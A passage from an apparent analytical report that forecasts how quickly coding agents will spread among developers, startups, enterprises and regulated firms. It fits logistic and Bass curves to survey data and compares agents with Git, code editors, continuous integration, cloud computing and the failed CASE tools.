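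Individual banks give some idea of how long the move takes. The American bank Capital One was using Amazon's cloud by 2014 and closed the last of its eight data centres in 2020, about six years later. Its executives were unusually committed to leaving their own data centres altogether, and it had a large staff of software engineers. Other big banks signed cloud contracts in the 2010s, but in the mid-2020s they were still running their core ledgers on mainframes, the large central computers that banks have used since the 1960s. Their move has already taken around ten years or more.

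### How US agencies approved cloud services

In 2011 the US government started the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, so that agencies would not each have to review the same cloud service from scratch. A supplier documents how its service meets a standard list of security requirements, which has more than 300 items for a service of moderate sensitivity. An independent assessor tests the service against the list, and an agency official reads the results and accepts the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the approval, while the supplier keeps reporting on its security every month.

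FedRAMP approval commonly took 12 to 18 months in the scheme's early years, and some suppliers waited longer. A redesign in 2016 aimed to cut this to under six months. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the scheme, said the wait for its own final review had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. These times are not directly comparable, because some start when the supplier applies and others when the finished file reaches the programme. None includes the months a supplier may spend rebuilding its product to qualify.

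Agencies with the most sensitive data waited longest, as banks did with their core systems. FedRAMP published its requirements for high-impact systems, such as those used by emergency services, only in 2016. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in 2019 that the number of FedRAMP approvals in use at 24 large agencies had risen from 390 to 926 in two years, but that 15 of the agencies sometimes used services without approval. The approval requirement delayed official adoption more than actual use, and a forecast for coding agents in government has to allow for the same difference.

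### How far apart the first and last groups were

The lag between two groups is the number of years between the first group reaching a given level and the second reaching it. For example, 49.3% of small firms bought cloud services in 2025. Large firms went from 35% in 2014 to 56% in 2018, so if their growth was steady, they passed 49.3% in late 2016, about eight years earlier. Without that assumption, the lag could be anywhere from seven to eleven years, because large firms could have passed 49.3% at any point between 2014 and 2018. The table applies the same method to other pairs.

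| Earlier group | Later group | Estimated lag | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Medium firms | About 4½ years | 2–7 years |
| Large firms | Small firms | About 8 years | 7–11 years |
| Information and communication firms | Hotels and restaurants | More than 11 years | No upper limit yet |
| Firms buying hosted email | Firms renting computing power | About 8 years | 7–9 years |
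| A bank's first cloud projects | The same bank's core systems | 6 years at Capital One | 6 to more than 10 years |

The first three lags measure breadth, meaning when firms first bought any cloud service. The last two are closer to measuring depth, and they matter more to a bank supervisor because a large bank could count as an early adopter and still need a decade to move the systems its customers depend on.

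## Calculating the speed of adoption

Percentage points per year are a poor measure of speed because they depend on how far along its S-curve a tool is. Git gained about five points a year between 2009 and 2011 and about six a year between 2015 and 2018, but measured by progress along the curve, it spread more than twice as fast in the earlier period. To compare tools at different stages, a forecaster fits an S-curve to each and calculates how long the full rise would take. The sources of the adoption figures did not publish such speeds, so all speeds below were calculated for this report from their percentages.

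### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here y is the share that has adopted by year t, L is the ceiling, m is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k is the slope, which sets how steep the S is. Growth depends on both how many people already use the tool and how many have yet to adopt it, so it is fastest in year m.

Once the forecaster has chosen a ceiling, two data points are enough to find k. The trick is to convert each share into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the adopters divided by the eventual adopters who are still to come:

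ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − m)

Taking log-odds turns the S-curve into a straight line whose slope, k, is the change in log-odds divided by the number of years. When the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds are −2.20 at 10% adoption and +2.20 at 90%. The difference is 4.39, or ln 81, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k years. A tool with a slope of 1 takes 4.4 years, and its odds of adoption multiply by about 2.7 every year.

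The 10% and 90% thresholds are a convention. Some researchers measure from 15% to 85%, which gives a time 21% shorter for the same curve.

### The Bass model

A logistic curve has no beginning, since it gives every tool a few users at any date in the past. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model that starts from zero at launch. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give it as:

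dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The rest either adopt independently at a rate p, perhaps because of an advertisement or an order from their employer, or copy existing users at a rate qF, which rises as the tool spreads. New adoption peaks ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch.

Marketing researchers have found that, for consumer products, p averages about 0.03 and q about 0.38. With these values, 3.6% of eventual adopters adopt in the first year, new adoption peaks after 6.2 years, and the 10-to-90 time is 9.5 years. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.41, the sum of p and q, gives a 10-to-90 time of 10.7 years, which is close enough for most purposes. As p shrinks towards zero, the Bass curve approaches a logistic with slope q.

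The Bass model is therefore worth using only when the launch date is clear and many people adopt without waiting to see what others do. This could happen if a supplier switched on an agent for every customer of its editor, or if a bank issued one to all its programmers. Otherwise the model adds a parameter that the data may not be sufficient to estimate. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted early in diffusion mispredicted later numbers of adopters by 47% on average. The study's best model, which represented each household's decision, was off by 16%.

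### Testing an early forecast of Git

Suppose a forecaster in 2011 had the Eclipse surveys of that year and of 2009, which put Git at 12.8% and 2.4%. With a ceiling of 100%, the calculation takes four steps:

1. The log-odds are ln(2.4/97.6) = −3.71 in 2009 and ln(12.8/87.2) = −1.92 in 2011.
2. The difference is 1.79 over two years, so the slope is 0.89 a year.
3. The 10-to-90 time is 4.39/0.89, or 4.9 years.
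4. Four more years at this slope bring the log-odds to 1.65 in 2015, which converts back to 84%.

Rounding the 2009 figure down to 2% would raise the slope to 0.99, cut the time to 4.5 years and lift the forecast for 2015 to 88%. Such a small error matters this much because 0.4 percentage points is a sixth of Git's 2009 share.

The forecast of 26% for 2012 was close to the 27% that the Eclipse survey found. But Git was at 69.3% in Stack Overflow's 2015 survey and did not reach 88% until the 2018 survey. The slope between those two surveys was only 0.41, which gives a 10-to-90 time of nearly 11 years.

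Git's share may have come in low because the two surveys reached different mixes of people. The change in the question can't explain the low result, because Stack Overflow let people name several systems, which should have raised Git's share. Adoption may also have slowed, with enthusiasts switching first and large firms following only when their old systems came up for replacement.

Two points cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the slope between them reflects any difference between the surveys as well as any change in behaviour. More points may not settle the question. Extending the 2009–2011 line gives 68% for 2014. The Eclipse survey found 43% that year, which suggests that the slowdown was real, but JRebel's survey of Java developers that spring found 69%. The forecast therefore looks accurate or far too high depending on which survey is used.

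Slowdowns are common but not universal. Van Den Bulte and Lilien report in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* that the estimated rate of imitation tends to fall as researchers add later data. Among Iowa farmers, however, adoption of hybrid corn sped up. It was 10% in 1933 and 40% in 1936, which implies 93% by 1941, but more than 99% had adopted it by then.

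### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

All the Git calculations above assume that everyone will eventually adopt. It would be better to estimate the ceiling from the data, but early data contain very little information about it. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that the first part of an S-curve shows how fast growth begins, while the ceiling depends on how growth slows, which has barely started by then. Two curves whose ceilings differ tenfold can look the same until they approach the lower ceiling. The problem is worse if early adopters differ from later ones, as Rogers thought they did, because early data then describe only the early adopters.

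*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias et al., 2020) proves that when imitation drives adoption in the Bass model, nobody can estimate the final number of adopters without bias until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak in new adoption has passed. The estimate needs roughly N^(2/3) recorded adoptions, where N is the final number. For a product that will eventually have a million users, that means 10,000 adoptions. At a constant exponential rate, growing from one user to 10,000 takes two-thirds as long as growing from one to a million. The rate of imitation is much easier to estimate than the final number.

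Curve-fitting software will still estimate a ceiling on adoption, but the estimate is usually too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Van Den Bulte and Lilien found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observed level. Refitting the curve with another year of data would give a higher ceiling.

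Stack Overflow's figures for the use of any AI tool show how unstable the result can be. *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives 44% for 2023, 62% for 2024 and 79% for 2025. Our World in Data confirms that the question stayed essentially the same in all three years, so this is one of the cleanest series available. The only logistic curve that passes through all three points has an impossible ceiling of 114%. If the 2025 figure had been 75%, the ceiling would have been 89%. A change in who responds to the survey could easily produce that four-point difference.

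A safer method is to choose the ceiling from other evidence and report the speed for more than one choice. Borrowing the growth rate from a similar product can also help. Sandberg and colleagues simulated 500 sets of five noisy points from the first half of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate, though individual estimates still varied widely. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes a version of this as the "analogical" approach, in which the forecaster takes a new product's parameters from similar existing ones, as in reference class forecasting.

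### The same calculation for coding agents

Stack Overflow found that 31% of respondents used AI agents at work in 2025 and 59% in late April 2026, about 0.9 years later. The log-odds rose from −0.80 to 0.36, so the slope is about 1.3 a year, and going from 10% to 90% adoption would take 3.4 years. At that pace, adoption would reach 90% by autumn 2027. If the slope dropped immediately to Git's later slope of 0.41 a year, adoption would not reach 90% until late 2030.

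The result does not depend much on how often someone must use an agent to count as a user. Use at least once a week rose from 23% to 50%, which gives 3.3 years, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%, which gives 3.1 years. Sampling error matters slightly more. If the 2026 figure is up to three points too high or too low, the time lies between 3.1 and 3.8 years. The 2026 sample also had a larger share of people who use no AI than the 2025 sample. Holding that share at its 2025 level and scaling up the other answers would put agent use at 64% and the time at 2.9 years.

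The ceiling has a larger effect. If only 80% of this population will ever use agents, the time falls to 2.7 years, and with a ceiling of 70% it falls to 2.1. A lower ceiling makes adoption look faster because 59% is then closer to the top. With either ceiling, adoption never reaches 90% of the population, so a forecaster who quotes a short 10-to-90 time should give the ceiling with it.

The Bass model's fit depends on the launch date, which the logistic calculation does not use. If agents launched at the start of 2024, when the earliest products were appearing, the two survey results and a ceiling of 100% give a p of about 0.13 and a q of about 1.0. Adoption then reaches 90% in autumn 2027, as in the logistic forecast. If agents launched at the start of 2025, shortly before they became common, a curve that reaches 31% by mid-2025 would reach about 70% by April 2026 even with no imitation,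 well above the 59% observed. The model would then fit only if existing users discouraged others from adopting, which seems unlikely. The exact launch date is unknown, so the logistic curve is the better choice.

Public code provides a separate check. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of established GitHub projects had adopted agents in February 2026, and 26.5% to 32.9% in April. Over two months, the lower estimates imply a 10-to-90 time of 3.2 years and the upper ones 3.7 years. The interval between the estimates might have been a few weeks shorter or longer, which widens the range to 2.4 to 4.6 years. The agreement with the survey is encouraging because the two methods share almost no sources of error. However, an agent's files and commits usually stay in a project after its developers stop using the agent, so a count of these traces can hardly fall and may exaggerate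 growth.

Based on Stack Overflow's weekly figures, agent use would not reach 90% until around the end of 2027, but JetBrains found that level in mid-2026. The choice of survey shifts the date by about a year and a half, more than any adjustment for sampling error.

### How a changed question distorts the slope

Combining two surveys gives even less plausible results than choosing between them. A forecaster who combined Stack Overflow's 23% for weekly use in 2025 with JetBrains' 90% a year later would calculate a 10-to-90 time of only 1.3 years. Most of that apparent speed comes from the difference between the two groups of respondents.

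Surveys by the same company can mislead in the same way. In January 2026, JetBrains found that 74% of developers used specialised AI tools, such as coding assistants, AI editors and agents. A logistic curve from that 74% to the 90% who used agents by the middle of the year gives a 10-to-90 time of about a year and a half. But the January figure covers assistants as well as agents and comes from a different JetBrains survey.

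Stack Overflow reported in October 2026 that 66% of AI users worked with coding agents. This cannot be compared directly with April's 59%, which covered all respondents. In April, 79% of respondents did not rule out using AI. If the same proportion applied in October, 66% of AI users would be about 52% of all respondents, which would suggest that agent use had fallen. But the second survey also had a different sample and its question offered a list of tools, so the figures do not show whether agent use rose or fell.

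Counting one product instead of the whole category has a similar effect. JetBrains found that the share of professional developers using Claude Code rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the middle of the year, while Codex's share rose from 3% to 16%. These increases imply 10-to-90 times of about 1.7 years for Claude Code and about one year for Codex. Both speeds partly measure how quickly developers switch between products, and Git's curve has the same weakness.

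### Editors, continuous integration and the cloud

Visual Studio Code rose from 7% of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2016 to 35% in 2018, a slope of 0.98, almost the same as Git's early pace. Extending that line with a ceiling of 100% gives 91% for 2021, but the actual figure was 71%. With a ceiling of 80%, which looks about right now that growth has flattened near 76%, the same early data give a forecast of 76% for 2021. Most of the first forecast's error came from setting the ceiling too high, though no one in 2018 could have known where it was. Calculated from the 2016 and 2021 figures, the 10-to-90 time is 6.3 years with a ceiling of 100% and 5.0 years with one of 80%.

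The choice of ceiling matters even more when the data are extended to 2025. The share rose only from 71% in 2021 to 75.9% in 2025. With an assumed ceiling of 100%, that growth implies that the climb from 10% to 90% takes 70 years, which is far too long for an editor that passed 70% in six years.

The only good count of projects using continuous integration (CI) is from 2016, when Hilton and colleagues found it in 40% of popular GitHub projects. To calculate a speed, the forecaster has to assume a starting point. If CI stood at 1% in 2001, when the first CI server came out, the 10-to-90 time is 15.7 years. If it stood at 1% in 2011, when Travis CI arrived, the time is 5.2 years, and if it had already reached 5% in 2011, the time is 8.6 years. The ceiling matters less, since lowering it to 70%, the rate among the most popular projects, shortens the first two times by about a year or less. Because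 the early history of CI is poorly recorded, any single figure for its speed would depend mostly on a guess about when adoption began.

Cloud computing has the best data and the slowest adoption. The share of EU firms that paid for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, which gives a slope of 0.15 and a 10-to-90 time of about 30 years. Growth between 2014 and 2018 implies a 10-to-90 time of 44 years, while growth between 2018 and 2021, which included the pandemic, implies 19. Assuming a ceiling of 80%, close to the level Finland has reached, shortens the overall estimate to 25 years. Counting free services adds about eight percentage points in Latvia, equal to two or three years of growth at the EU's pace.

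The table brings these calculations together. The central figures assume a ceiling of 100%.

| Tool and what the figures count | Data used | Slope per year | 10-to-90 time | Range | What produces the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git, main system of Eclipse respondents | 2.4% (2009) to 12.8% (2011) | 0.89 | 4.9 years | 4.0–6.3 | Using 2009–10 or 2010–11 alone |
| Git, any use among Stack Overflow respondents | 69.3% (2015) to 88.4% (2018) | 0.41 | 10.8 years | 8.2–10.8 | Ceiling of 95% or 100% |
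| Visual Studio Code, Stack Overflow respondents | 7% (2016) to 71% (2021) | 0.70 | 6.3 years | 4.2–8.7 | Ceiling of 80% or 100%, and shorter periods |
| CI, popular GitHub projects | Assumed 1% (2001 or 2011) to 40% (2016) | 0.28–0.84 | No central figure | 5–16 | Start date |
| Cloud, EU firms with ten or more workers | 17.8% (2014) to 52.7% (2025) | 0.15 | 30 years | 19–44 | Shorter periods |
| Cloud, EU firms with 250 or more workers | 35% (2014) to 84.7% (2025) | 0.21 | 21 years | 15–21 | Ceiling of 90% or 100% |
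| Any AI tool, Stack Overflow respondents | 44% (2023) to 79% (2025) | 0.78 | 5.6 years | 5.3–6.0 | Using either year alone |
| Coding agents, Stack Overflow respondents | 31% (2025) to 59% (April 2026) | 1.3 | 3.4 years | 2.1–3.8 | Ceiling of 70% or 100%, and sampling error |
| Coding agents, established GitHub projects | 22.2% (February 2026) to 26.5% (April 2026) | 1.4 | 3.2 years | 2.4–4.6 | Search dates, and lower or upper estimates |

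Agents have the steepest slope in the table, but their range overlaps with the early years of Git and Visual Studio Code, both of which later slowed. A fairer comparison uses a similar part of each curve. Visual Studio Code went from 35% to 51% between 2018 and 2019, which gives a 10-to-90 time of 6.7 years. Git went from 27% to 43% in the Eclipse surveys between 2012 and 2014, which gives 12.4 years. Over a similar range, agents had a 10-to-90 time of 3.4 years, about twice as fast as Visual Studio Code and more than three and a half times as fast as Git.

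Adoption of Git and Visual Studio Code eventually slowed to roughly half its early pace. If adoption of agents slowed by the same proportion from April 2026, 90% of Stack Overflow's respondents would use them by early 2029. That is a little over a year later than the straight-line projection and nearly two years earlier than the projection from Git's later slope.

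## Testing whether the earlier tools are a fair comparison

Coding agents appear to be spreading about twice as fast as Visual Studio Code did, but the earlier tools may not be a fair comparison. Version control, code editors, continuous integration (CI) and cloud computing all succeeded, so their histories don't show how often promising tools fail. Agents also differ from all four in ways that could make them spread faster or slower.

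### A tool that stalled

The histories so far include failures, but only of single products. Mercurial lost to Git and Travis CI lost to GitHub Actions, yet most developers who left them moved to another tool of the same kind. A fairer reference class would include a whole category of tools whose adoption stalled.

Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) is a well-documented example. Suppliers in the 1980s and early 1990s sold CASE tools to automate the planning, design and building of software. An analyst typically drew a system as diagrams, the tool stored the design in a shared database called a data dictionary, and some products generated code from it. Jones (1991) noted in *The Benefits of CASE*, a report for clients of the consultancy Butler Cox, that suppliers claimed tenfold productivity gains and error-free applications. Worldwide sales nearly quadrupled in three years, to about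 $750 million in 1990, and buyers could choose from more than 1,000 products.

CASE was widespread by the usual measure, the share of organisations using it, but it supported only a minority of their development work. Jones surveyed 75 organisations and found that 88% of respondents used CASE, for 27% of their development work. In an American survey of 300 organisations, 80% used it, for 10% of the work.

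Studies of everyday use found much less of it. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites one in which 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used a year after their introduction, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used. For *Promise and problems* (1993), Howard and Rai wrote to 2,740 American information systems departments and found that CASE was widely purchased but rarely part of daily work. *A Structural Model for CASE Adoption Behavior* (Rai and Patnayakuni, 1996) still described the adoption rate as low.

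Surveys of CASE disagreed as much as surveys of agents do now. Kemerer also mentions a survey of 63 leading organisations in which only 24% used CASE at all, less than a third of the share in the American survey Jones quotes.

### Why firms left CASE on the shelf

CASE required a large investment of money and time before it brought any benefit. Most tools cost about £4,000 per user, and many were of little use until the data dictionary held a reasonable amount of information. Staff also had to learn a design method along with the software. Forecasts of when a team would regain its old productivity ranged from six months to more than two years. One trade publication that Kemerer quotes told managers to expect half the normal output for six months, normal output for the next six, and gains of 30% to 50% after that. On those figures, a team loses three months of work in the first six months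 and doesn't make it up until 18 to 22 months after it started. Managers who expected an immediate gain could easily give up before then.

Even firms that persisted with CASE often found the gains disappointing. In Jones's survey, 70% of members got less than they had expected in every area. A comparison of projects in Butler Cox's database suggested that design tools typically lowered productivity and quality, although code generators improved both. CASE also connected poorly to the languages and programs firms already had, which could confine it to new projects.

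Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, in *The effective use of automated application development tools*, followed projects in 15 large North American companies for four years and analysed the 57 that were finished. Teams that used the building and testing tools more were more likely to run late. Teams that combined heavy CASE use with formal design methods performed 50% better, while in teams that worked informally the tools seemed to add to the chaos. They concluded that the tools might act as a "magnifier" of whatever process a team already had, and Google's DORA researchers now describe AI in much the same way. Teams in the study largely chose how much to use the tools, so some of the lateness may reflect harder projects.

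Some developers also told the researchers that they were less willing to use CASE because it had been overhyped, even when they expected it to improve their work.

Counting CASE as a failure lowers a forecast for agents, because it raises the estimated chance that the next tool stalls from 17% to 29%. These figures come from Laplace's rule of succession, a rough rule for small samples that estimates the chance of failure by adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of cases. Four successes and no failures give one in six, and adding CASE gives two in seven. The rule treats the tools as random draws, which they aren't, and a forecaster who looked harder for forgotten tools would get a higher figure. Jones, for example, saw the same early pattern of huge claims and poor results in fourth-generation languages, which were meant to let people write business software with much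 less code.

CASE stalled before everyday use became common, but 37% to 68% of respondents in the 2026 surveys already used agents daily. An agent can also fix a bug on the first afternoon, whereas CASE users first had to fill in a dictionary. The chance that developers will abandon agents is therefore well below 29%. The CASE record is more useful as a warning that a firm can buy a licence for every programmer and still have agents do little of its work.

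### What should speed agents up

A team that adopts an agent has almost nothing to migrate. The agent reads the code where it is, whereas moving to Git meant converting a project's history and moving to the cloud meant transferring live data.

Suppliers can also reach developers through products they already use, such as editors that accept extensions, or paid ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which include Codex and Claude Code. Editors had some of this advantage too, since Microsoft had put Visual Studio Code in front of millions of programmers. The bigger difference is that suppliers can change how people use a coding agent after they have adopted it. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, users who left their settings alone began to delegate more authority to the agent.

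Some managers have ordered their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told teams to show why AI could not do a job before they asked to hire someone. A few months later Brian Armstrong of Coinbase said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not trying the company's AI coding tools. Rogers found that decisions from above generally produce the fastest adoption, but managers may later reconsider them. British Gas reportedly made a strategic commitment to one product in one of the largest CASE deals of its time, and was reviewing the decision by 1991. Orders from management probably raise the number of licences and log-ins much more reliably than the amount of useful work.

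The biggest difference between coding agents and the earlier tools is how quickly the models improve. Visual Studio Code did roughly the same job in 2018 as in 2016, but an agent that fails at a task in January may manage it by summer, so people who gave up on it have a reason to try again.

In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Most used the editor Cursor. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. Robbes and colleagues point out that the developers accepted only 44% of the AI-generated code and spent 9% of their time waiting for the AI. The agents of that period were also limited, and the developers worked alongside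 them instead of leaving them to finish tasks alone.

METR then ran a second trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early 2025, and may partly reflect a learning dip like the one CASE users went through. The gap between developers' estimates and their measured times matters more now, because most evidence on time saved still comes from asking people.

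### Cost and trust

Git and Visual Studio Code are free however much a person uses them. An agent uses computing power at every step, and the prompt sent to the model grows with each step of a long task. In June 2025 Cursor replaced the fixed number of fast requests in its $20 monthly plan with a $20 allowance of model usage. Some heavy users ran up unexpected charges, and the company apologised and offered refunds. Usage-based pricing is unlikely to stop people from trying an agent, so it limits how much each person uses one more than how many people use one. Cloud suppliers also charge by use, which helped to attract start-ups.

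Distrust has so far had a similar effect. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, yet the share using agents nearly doubled within a year. People seem willing to use a tool they don't trust as long as they can check its work. Their caution shows more in what they let agents do, and most say they rarely or never leave agents to run unattended.

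### The review bottleneck

Checking the work takes people's time, and agents have greatly increased the amount to check. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). GitHub is rebuilding its systems to accept changes up to 35 times faster, but a team can't speed up its reviewers that much. If reviewing and testing make up two-fifths of the work on a typical change, even an agent that wrote the code instantly would let the team finish only 2.5 times as many changes.

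Records from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, show part of this. Developers usually work on a feature branch, a separate line of work, and merge it into the main branch when it is ready. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (February 2026) found that the median team's activity rose 15% in a year on feature branches but fell 7% on the main branch. Among the top tenth of teams, activity rose almost 50% on feature branches and was essentially flat on the main branch.

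The gap between feature-branch and main-branch activity was still growing in August. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter, analysed more than 22 million workflows, or automated runs, from that month. Since the first quarter, the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen by 40%, against 17% on main branches. The median main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter. The top 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier, so a few teams have found ways to merge much more.

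Broken code explains less of the delay than it did in early 2026. CircleCI (2026) reported in July that 76.7% of main-branch runs succeeded in the second quarter, up from 70.8% in the first but still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. Confident Commit suggests that developers are starting more work than they can finish. It applies Little's law, which holds that the average time a change spends in a stable system equals the number of changes in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team that finishes 10 changes a week with 20 in progress takes an average of two weeks per change. If agents let it work on 40 at once and it still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks.

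These figures count pipeline runs, and Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery* that a run is neither a release nor a finished feature. Bowley considers the feature-branch numbers almost meaningless as a measure of throughput because they show only that people are writing more code. An agent that runs the tests after every edit would also raise the count without producing more changes. The flat median on the main branch is harder to dismiss.

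Atlassian, which sells project management software, found signs of the same strain in its 2026 survey. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed appreciably less friction in their work than before AI, and engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. Given METR's first trial, neither the 68% nor the 26% can safely be treated as a measure of hours actually saved. The share may have fallen because developers became more realistic or because the survey reached different people.

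A review bottleneck reduces the benefit of agents, but it may not slow their spread. Zhao and colleagues suspected that reviewers had become the bottleneck after projects adopted CI, but CI kept spreading. Teams can also avoid the bottleneck by letting agents review one another's code or by reviewing less. Faros AI found that unreviewed merges rose with AI use, which suggests that some teams already review less. In those teams, delegated authority would grow because nobody had time to check the agents' work, without anyone deciding that the agents deserved it.

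### The dispute over pace

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from changes in how people and firms work. They argue that the pace of the last step depends on how quickly organisations and institutions can change, however fast the models improve. Factories, for example, took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

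The argument that AI is a normal technology does not depend on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood that view. They also wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

*AI 2027*, a report co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out the opposite view. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises it as a forecast that AI systems will soon reach human-level intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves, greatly accelerating science and economic growth. On this view, slow institutions matter less because AI does much of the work of adapting to AI.

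Whether the earlier tools are a fair comparison for coding agents depends on what slowed the adoption of those tools. Some of the delay came from the work needed to adopt them. Projects without tests got little from CI, and banks had to untangle decades-old programs before moving them to the cloud. An agent can write tests and convert old code, so it could shorten these delays for its own adoption. The rest came from waiting for permission, such as a bank's negotiations over audit rights or a government agency's security review. Faster coding doesn't make supervisors decide sooner, and may give them more to examine.

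People who expected fast AI progress have recently made the more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In March 2025, Todd himself extrapolated existing trends to forecast AI's abilities at the end of 2026, and progress was faster than he forecast.

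This record doesn't settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said that models would improve slowly. Forecasters can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about how quickly firms will change the way they work.

Todd found that company leaders' predictions held up well if "six months" was taken to mean six to 18 months. A forecaster can apply this like one of Flyvbjerg's uplifts and multiply a supplier's predicted time by one to three, so that "within a year" becomes one to three years. The factor is based on predictions about AI in general, from a single period of very fast progress when one surprise could make many forecasts wrong at once. It is better suited to predicting what agents will be able to do than when a bank will approve them.

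### Matching each tool to a forecast

The objections affect breadth, depth and delegated authority differently, so no single earlier tool is a good match for agents. Code editors are the best guide to individual use, where agents face few of the obstacles that slowed Git. CI is the best guide to depth, because teams often installed it without adopting the habits that made it useful. The cloud is the best guide to delegated authority in regulated firms, where someone outside the development team has to approve the risk. CASE belongs in the table as the pessimistic comparison.

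| Earlier tool | What it best predicts about agents | Why it fits | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editors | Breadth: how many individual developers use an agent | One person can install it in minutes and drop it the same day | Editors were mostly free and created no extra work for reviewers |
| Version control | Breadth among teams: when a team settles on a shared agent and rules for using it | Colleagues have to agree, which delays the start | Agents hold little past work, so a team can switch again easily |
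| Continuous integration | Depth: how much of a team's work goes through agents | Its value depends on tests and habits that take longer to build than the tool takes to install | Agents can write some of the missing tests themselves |
| Cloud computing | Delegated authority in regulated firms | Security staff, lawyers and supervisors have to accept the risk, and core systems come last | Suppliers can widen an agent's authority by changing a default |
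| CASE tools | The chance that firms pay for agents and make little use of them | Managers bought on large promises, and the gains depended on how well a team already worked | Many developers already use agents every day |

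## Forecasting adoption in startups, large enterprises and regulated firms

For this forecast, a startup is a company less than five years old whose main business is software. A large enterprise has at least 250 workers, the threshold Eurostat uses. A regulated firm must answer to a sector regulator for its software changes, as in banking, health care, energy or government supply. Many firms fit two of these definitions. Goldman Sachs is both large and regulated, but it belongs with the regulated firms because its regulatory duties probably restrict its use of agents more than its size does. Government agencies also belong in that group because they buy and change software under similar rules.

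The forecast dates three levels of adoption, each with a threshold that a later survey could check:

- **Weekly use:** 80% of developers in that kind of firm use a coding agent at work at least once a week.
- **Routine delegation:** half of merged changes began as a whole task that a developer handed to an agent.
- **No human review:** teams merge or deploy a quarter of their changes without anyone reading them, leaving out routine updates by bots.

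### Use by industry and firm size

The best figures by industry come from Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey of 1,100 people.

| Industry | Use agents daily |
|---|---|
| Fintech | 55% |
| Media and advertising | 50% |
| Software development | 44% |
| Transport and supply chain | 41% |
| Manufacturing | 38% |
| Health care | 36% |
| Government | 35% |
| Banking and financial services | 31% |
| Retail and consumer services | 31% |
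| Internet, telecoms and information services | 31% |
| Computer systems design | 28% |
| Higher education | 26% |
| Energy | 17% |

Stack Overflow did not report how many people answered in each industry. An even split would put about 85 people in each, and software development probably had far more. If only 40 people answered for an industry, chance could move its figure by about 15 points in either direction. Health care, government and banking would then be indistinguishable. The 24-point gap between fintech and banking would be only slightly larger than the 21 points that chance could produce. Energy's 17% would still be clearly below the survey's average of 37%.

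Data on adoption by firm size are worse, because the regular series count AI of every kind. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey and Eurostat both ask firms whether they use AI at all. The index from Ramp, which issues company payment cards, counts firms that pay an AI supplier. An accountant's chatbot subscription would count in any of them. The wide gap that Eurostat found between large and smaller firms is therefore weak evidence about software teams.

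In a survey for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, Anthropic, which sells coding agents, found that 91% of enterprises use them for production code, compared with 83% of small and mid-sized businesses. This is weak evidence that developers at enterprises use agents more, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one team uses them.

### Startups

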